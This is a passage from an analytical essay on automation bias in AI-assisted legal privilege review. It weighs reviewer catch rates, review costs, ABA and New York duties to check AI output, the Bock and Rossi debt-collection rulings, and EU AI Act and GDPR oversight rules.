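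People can also miss a rare kind of target while finding many of a more common kind. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people searched for specific objects and for any object in certain categories. When the two kinds were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category targets. When only one target in five was a category target, they missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category targets. Privilege tools that flag documents broadly could create a similar imbalance. An attorney who spends the day correcting false "privileged" labels will feel that she is catching errors, but may still overlook the much rarer email that the tool wrongly marked "not privileged".

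These experiments involve looking for objects in images, which is different from reading. In the Los Angeles trial, only about 6% of the requirements had a defect, but law students with the assistant missed 16% of the defects. They had to answer a specific question about each requirement, which may have kept them from skimming. The contract lawyers in the opioid study did worse. Responsive documents made up about 7% of their sample, and they wrongly rejected about a third of them. Neither study varied how common the defects or responsive documents were, so rarity may not be the reason for these misses.

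The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that tested seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets: short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms. Because slower responses did not help, the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested may not help reviewers catch rare model errors. Their AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and a good privilege model would be wrong much less often.

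A legal team could copy the successful remedy by starting each day with a short practice set from a closed case. Many suggestions in the set would be wrong, and attorneys would immediately learn the right answers. The team could also put riskier documents in a separate queue. Suppose 500 emails contain ten wrong labels, and five of these are among the 50 emails with outside recipients. If those 50 emails had their own queue, one label in ten there would be wrong, compared with one in fifty across all the emails. The drawback is that errors would be rarer in the remaining 450 emails, at one in ninety.

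### A second reviewer or a named one

A second reviewer helps most if both attorneys work independently and keep checking as carefully as they would alone. If each catches 60% of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 84%

The benefit of a second reviewer can disappear if each attorney checks less carefully because the other will also look. If one careful attorney catches 60% of errors, two who each catch 40% will together catch only 64%. If each catches less than about 37%, the pair will catch fewer errors than the one careful attorney.

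The evidence on whether a second person helps varies with how the two work. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that a single screener with test images added to their work did not detect more than two screeners. These results favour a blind second review over two attorneys working together.

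Letting attorneys choose which documents to send to a colleague takes less work but can leave errors unchecked. Among the veterinary radiologists, those who saw the AI's answers from the start were more likely than those who decided first to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A colleague who receives only the disagreements will check the overrides but never see the wrong labels that the first attorney accepted.

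Making one named attorney responsible for each document keeps two people from relying on each other. But fear of blame could make her mark too many emails "privileged", much as bail judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain. A firm could reduce this pressure by reviewing wrongly withheld emails as well as disclosures, and by asking both whether she looked at the relevant evidence and whether the label was right.

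### The cost for a queue of 500 documents

Suppose two attorneys together review 500 emails a day for privilege. Each email takes 100 seconds, so the queue takes 13.9 attorney-hours. At $180 an hour, each review costs $5. The model mislabels ten emails a day. The attorneys catch six of these errors, and each one they miss costs $2,000 on average. Over 20 working days, they miss 80 of 200 wrong labels. An extra hour of review pays for itself if it prevents 0.09 errors, or about one error for every 11 extra hours.

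| Design | Extra work (assumed) | Hours added per day | Extra errors to catch in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for each rejection | 20 seconds on 16 emails | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reason for rejections and 10% of acceptances | 20 seconds on 64 emails | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Daily practice set with feedback | 10 emails for each attorney | 0.6 | 1 |
| Deciding first | 10 seconds on every email | 1.4 | 2.5 |
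| Reason for every decision | 20 seconds on every email | 2.8 | 5 |
| 30-second wait | At most 30 seconds on every email | Up to 4.2 | Up to 7.5 |
| Independent second review | 100 seconds on every email | 13.9 | 25 |

The wait may cost much less than the table shows, because attorneys can read the email while they wait. Asking attorneys for reasons only when they reject the model's classification takes little time, about $320 worth over the 20 days, but if this deterred even one correct override, the loss would be six times as much.

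An independent second review has to find 25 of the 80 missed errors to break even. A second attorney with a 60% catch rate would find 48, which is enough even with some extra time for settling disagreements. But if both attorneys check less carefully because they rely on each other, the second review loses money once each attorney's catch rate falls below about 48%.

If the attorneys open only 50 of the 500 emails and batch-approve the rest unread, they save 12.5 hours a day, worth $45,000 over the 20 days. But they would catch about 12 errors instead of 120, and the 108 additional missed errors would cost $216,000. As in the routing example, which uses the same prices, skipping the review saves money only if fewer than about one label in 240 is wrong.

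When attorneys decide first, the correct labels they overturn may matter more than the added hours. If the veterinary radiologists' results carried over exactly, the catch rate would rise by four percentage points, or eight errors in 20 days, and the false override rate by two points, or 196 emails. At $100 per false override, the design would lose money, because it would have to catch about 12 additional errors, rather than the eight expected, to cover the overrides and the extra time. If each missed error cost $20,000, catching two additional errors would be enough to break even.

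## What does the law require of an attorney who accepts a suggestion?

An attorney who accepts a model's suggestion is as responsible for the label as if she had chosen it herself. American rules require her to check AI output, but they describe how much checking she must do in words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", and none of the main ones includes a measure of how many of the model's mistakes she catches. Her signature usually serves as a promise that she checked. Judges have examined whether attorneys kept that promise mainly in debt-collection cases, where computer records showed how long an attorney had a file open.

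### Checking and supervising

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued its first ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The opinion is guidance, since each state adopts and enforces its own rules for lawyers. It bases the duty to check AI output on the duty of competence in the ABA's Model Rule 1.1. *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI*, a guide to the opinion by the law firm Joseph Hollander, explains that uncritical reliance on a tool can lead to wrong advice for clients or misleading statements to courts. How much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task, according to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024). A lawyer may check less if her experience with a tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

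In the opinion's example closest to document review, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already compared its summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The opinion doesn't specify the size of that set. If she checks 30 contracts and finds no mistakes, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 10%, which could still mean about 100 bad summaries among 1,000 contracts.

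Such a test also measures only the tool. The opinion doesn't require the firm to find out how many of the tool's mistakes attorneys notice when they review its suggestions. Williams adds that experience with a tool may not carry over from one job to the next. A lawyer who has had good results with a tool on short documents may not realise that it does worse on long ones, and a vendor can change the model without changing its name.

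Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 extend responsibility to the people who run the review. Partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers (5.1) and its other staff and contractors (5.3) within the professional rules. Anyone who directly supervises a reviewer has a similar duty. Under Opinion 512, which applies both rules to AI, managers should set clear policies on its use and train people. A partner who sets a pace too fast for anyone to read the documents may therefore have breached her own duty, even if a contract lawyer clicked "accept".

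A written policy is not enough by itself. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in June 2026, a law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. According to Williams, one of the firm's lawyers filed documents with AI hallucinations anyway, and the court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI tools. Williams points out that the policy required lawyers to verify output but did not specify how much verification this tool and task needed.

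New York's court rules now include the duty to check. Part 161, in force since June 1, 2026, covers civil and criminal cases in all the state's courts, under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026) explains that lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. In its notice to lawyers, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) says every attorney who uses AI has a duty to review such papers carefully and make sure they contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Williams reads the rule more narrowly, as a model text that binds people only where a judge has adopted it. Even on that reading, a separate New York rule already makes anyone who signs a court paper responsible for it.

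Part 161 covers papers submitted to a court. It could apply to a creditor's lawyer who uses AI to prepare a request for default judgment. It probably doesn't apply to an attorney who accepts the AI's "not privileged" label on Dana Ruiz's email, because the label stays in the review software and the email goes to the other side, not the judge.

### Signing for a whole production

The main federal rule for documents that one party hands to another is Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires an attorney to sign each discovery response. Her signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes the response complies with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. If she certifies this wrongly and without substantial justification, the court must sanction her, her client or both.

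Rule 26(g) requires an attorney to make a reasonable inquiry before signing. But one signature can cover 100,000 documents, and the attorney who signs may not have reviewed any of them. The rule does not require an attorney to approve each label, unlike California's requirement that county counsel approve each covenant redaction. The inquiry concerns the process as a whole, so an attorney can satisfy the rule even if some labels are wrong.

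Lawyers disagree about what evidence shows that the process was reasonable. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks on using recall and other validation statistics for this purpose. They also cite a reply in which Grossman and Cormack question relying on recall to judge whether discovery succeeded. Court orders vary too. In February 2024, the federal court handling lawsuits over social media addiction told each party to take reasonable steps to validate its review, without specifying any. In a 2023 case between Blue Cross insurers and Walgreens, an Illinois court provided a worksheet for estimating how many responsive documents a review had missed and how important they were. In April 2025, a New Jersey court set out a validation protocol for litigation over insulin prices. In the LinkedIn case of June 2026, the court refused to order more error figures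 than LinkedIn had offered.

A court couldn't judge from a recall figure alone how well the attorneys had checked the model, because the figure doesn't separate documents that the model never flagged from documents that attorneys wrongly rejected.

Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that discloses a privileged document in a federal case keeps the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. If the valve maker's lawyers released Ruiz's email by mistake and asked for it back, they could cite their tests of the model and their samples of its "not privileged" labels as reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. The other side could answer that nobody had given the software a list of the company's lawyers, which is a basic precaution in a privilege review.

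The rule doesn't require an attorney to have read the email. The committee that drafted it wrote in an official note that using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as taking reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. A careful process can therefore preserve the company's privilege even if the attorney who accepted the label was careless. The company can also lose the privilege because its process was poor, even if the attorney did her best with the information on her screen.

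Under Rule 502(d), a judge can also order in advance that disclosures in the case won't waive privilege, which can make it unnecessary to argue about how careful anyone was. Such an order protects the company's legal right to the email, but the opposing lawyers will still have read it. The order also removes one of the few occasions for a court to examine how the review worked.

### Four seconds in New Jersey

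Courts examine individual reviews much more closely in debt-collection cases. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits debt collectors from making false or misleading statements. Courts have held that an attorney's signature on a collection letter implies that an attorney was "meaningfully involved" in the case. If no attorney was, the letter is misleading, even if the recipient owes the money.

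In 2011, the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000 on behalf of Midland Funding, which had bought the debt. The firm's software was simpler than a language model, but the arrangement resembled a modern review queue. Programs and non-lawyer staff checked each debtor's data for problems such as bankruptcy, a bad address or an expired time limit for suing, then filled in a standard complaint and sent it to an attorney, Ralph Gulko. He saw the complaint on one monitor and a summary of the data, with any warnings, on the other. If everything matched, he typed "GD", for "good", and the software added his signature.

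Gulko usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day. On October 20, 2011, he reviewed 673, approved 663 and rejected ten. Computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. If Gulko had spent eight hours that day doing nothing but reviewing complaints, he would have averaged 43 seconds on each.

Judge Kevin McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, ruled for Bock. He had no objection to automation, and he accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review is enough, but concluded that "a four-second scan is not it". Under his test, a signed complaint is misleading unless the attorney has done two things:

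- drafted the complaint or reviewed it carefully
- made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient for a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claim.

Gulko failed both parts. The second matters more for AI review, because more time with the same two screens would not have helped him. The complaint's first allegation was that Midland now owned Bock's account, but nobody at the firm had looked at the document that transferred the debt or at the credit card agreement. Gulko could only compare the complaint with the data it was generated from. An attorney who checks a model's label against the model's own summary is in a similar position.

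McNulty added that he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned what was in those documents some other way. He also rejected the argument that earlier checks by staff and software made up for the attorney's short review. The firm objected that nothing in the complaint was false, but he considered this irrelevant because the complaint misleadingly implied that an attorney had examined the case.

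Earlier courts had drawn similar conclusions from how little time attorneys spent on each file and how many files they handled. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), a federal appeals court found that looking at each debtor's data for a few seconds was "ministerial" (clerical) and not an exercise of legal judgment. In *Boyd v. Wexler* (2001), the same court considered a firm whose three lawyers sent out more than 50,000 collection letters a month. One of them testified that he reviewed each file, but the court held that a jury could disbelieve him. If the three had done nothing but review letters for eight hours a day, 21 days a month, they would have had about 36 seconds for each.

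### Six minutes in Wisconsin

A later case suggests that a quick review can be enough if the attorney has the right documents. Kirk Emick, an attorney at the Kohn Law Firm, spent 5 minutes and 42 seconds on Natalie Rossi's case before the firm sued her for a credit card debt. Rossi sued the firm in return, and Judge James Peterson (2020), in *Rossi, Natalie v. Kohn Law Firm, S.C.*, found no evidence that Emick's signature was misleading.

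| | *Bock* | *Rossi* |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the file | 4 seconds | 5 minutes 42 seconds, over two reviews |
| What the attorney checked | Complaint against the client's summary data | Account statements, time limit, staff notes and complaint |
| Complaints rejected | 10 of 673 in one day | 652 in a year, out of an unstated total |
| Judge's view of the review | Not meaningful | Sufficient |
| Result | $1,000 for the debtor | Case dismissed |

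Peterson pointed out that the appeals court for his region had never set a minimum time, and that a claim for an unpaid credit card bill is often simple. Emick could rely on paralegals for much of the factual work, as long as he understood their tasks and could confirm that they had done them. Peterson also distinguished a lawyer's involvement from the quality of the work, since the statute prohibits misrepresentation and, in his words, "even a poor lawyer is not necessarily deceptive".

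Neither judge had to consider how well the attorney caught errors. Their rejections show that both attorneys sometimes said no, but nobody counted the bad complaints they approved. As a rough comparison, about 4% of the Los Angeles default judgments that Worledge and colleagues audited should have been refused. If the same share of Gulko's 673 complaints should have been rejected, that would be about 27 complaints, and his ten rejections could have caught at most 37% of them. The true share in New Jersey is unknown, so ten could also have been the correct number of rejections.

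### The appeal and the law now

Judge Rendell (2016), writing for the appeals court in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, sent the case back without ruling on how much review an attorney must do. The lower court had to decide whether Bock had *standing* to sue in a federal court, which requires a concrete injury. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court had held in *Spokeo v. Robins* that a violation of a statute isn't always a concrete injury.

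Back in the trial court, Judge McNulty (2017) held in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* that the right not to be misled by a debt collector was substantial enough to give Bock standing. He restored the judgment for $1,000, the most an individual can recover under the statute without proving actual loss.

A debtor who brought the same claim today would have a harder time. In March 2026, the same New Jersey court dismissed a case about a misleading collection letter, according to Orrick's *Court grants post-settlement motion to dismiss in long-running FDCPA putative class action* (2026). The court followed appeals court rulings that receiving a misleading statement, or even being confused by it, is not an injury unless it has some further consequence. Rossi also lost on this ground, because she admitted owing the money and could not show that a longer review would have changed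 anything. Peterson's approval of the six-minute review was only his second reason for ruling against her.

*Bock*'s two-part test therefore remains one trial judge's reading of the statute, which other courts may follow or reject. A debtor would have the best chance of using it if a proper review would have revealed a real defence, such as an expired time limit, because she could then argue that the missing review harmed her.

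In 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Pressler and two of its partners to pay a $1 million penalty. It found that the firm's attorneys generally spent less than a few minutes on a case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds, before suing. The order banned the firm from suing without reviewing documents on the individual account, and required it to keep electronic records showing that it followed the procedures. The order is more specific than the ethics rules about what an attorney must review and how to prove that she reviewed it.

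The bureau later proposed a general standard under which an attorney would count as meaningfully involved if she reviewed the court paper and personally reviewed the information supporting it. It dropped the proposal in 2020 after debt collectors and consumer advocates objected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's Final Collections Rule* (2020). The collectors feared more litigation over what the standard meant, and the advocates thought it too lenient. The bureau maintained that the doctrine itself had a valid basis in the statute.

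None of these decisions binds an attorney who reviews emails for privilege, because she isn't collecting a consumer debt, but they show how a court might use the records that review software keeps. Williams cites Gerald Lebovits, a New York judge, who concluded that the only evidence courts now have about AI-assisted work is of the process, such as draft histories, metadata and logs of prompts. Even that evidence may be hard to obtain, since a New York trial court held in *Assini v. Hayward* in June 2026 that a litigant's prompts were conditionally protected as trial preparation.

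### European law

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in explicitly mentioning automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Suppliers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The duty does not cover most of the software in this field. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case, so an assistant like the one in Los Angeles would probably qualify if a European court used it. Document-review software used by one party to a lawsuit generally would not qualify. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses, including those in courts, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

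Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty falls on the wrong party. Article 14 requires the supplier to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and depends partly on motivation and working conditions that the supplier doesn't control. The user organisation has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. A court could therefore buy a tool that clearly warns about automation bias, give its staff four minutes a case, and still not address the main cause of the bias.

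Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that an official over-relied on a system requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many legal decisions that is disputed or impossible to establish. They propose that the technical standards now being written to support the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Even then, requiring awareness is a weak safeguard, because an official who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong label.

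Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A company might expect to avoid the article by having an employee make the final decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held on December 7, 2023, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the woman's protection, because the bank couldn't explain how the score was produced and the agency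 could refuse to.

The evidence of strong reliance was essentially an override rate. The German court that referred the case said a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That pattern is a sensible warning sign of reliance, but bank staff might have refused many of the same applicants without the score, much as the Dane County judges often matched recommendations they hadn't seen.

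Article 22 matters more when a label has a legal effect on a person, as it clearly does when it leads a court to enter judgment against a debtor. Labeling a company's email "privileged" usually has no such effect, so the ruling is unlikely to reach most document review.

### The case against prescribing review

Williams's main objection to the American rules is that they require attorneys to decide how closely to check a tool's work when most of the information needed for that decision is missing. An attorney needs to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Courts and bar associations have little of this information, so they prescribe procedures such as training, written policies, pilot tests and review before signing.

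The New York state bar association tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy, though it acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. When the state's court system approves a tool for its own staff, the approval means that the technology is safe to use, not that it suits a particular legal task. The bar advises legal aid organisations, which have little money for research, to establish their own error rates. At least one New York judge has had to improvise reliability experiments in the middle of a case.

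Williams himself offers the best reply to this criticism, the example of document review. In document review, unlike in drafting a brief, the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right labels for a sample at a reasonable cost, and the legal standard tolerates some error. A legal team can therefore measure a model's performance on its own documents without waiting for a national benchmark. The Los Angeles trial has even produced some evidence on Williams's third question, how often reviewers notice mistakes, though only for debt cases and for students using one tool.

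The reply is more convincing for responsiveness than for privilege. Missing 5% of the responsive documents may be acceptable, but disclosing a single privileged email can damage a client, as citing a single invented case can ruin a brief.

Defenders of the rules could add that a duty of care can be justified without statistics. The duty makes clear who is responsible for a mistake, and it gives attorneys a reason to check the output. Williams concedes that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it. That point is convincing for errors that are visible in the output, such as an invented case, which a lawyer can look up in a minute.

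For omissions, Williams argues that reviewing the output can't satisfy the duty "even in principle", because the output doesn't show what is missing. That is true of the quote from Tom Okafor's advice, but a search of the same collection could find the email in which Ruiz forwarded it. In document review, a court could require that search as well as the attorney's signature. Judges who already order parties to estimate recall could also ask for the attorneys' catch rate, which would give parties a way to prove "careful review".
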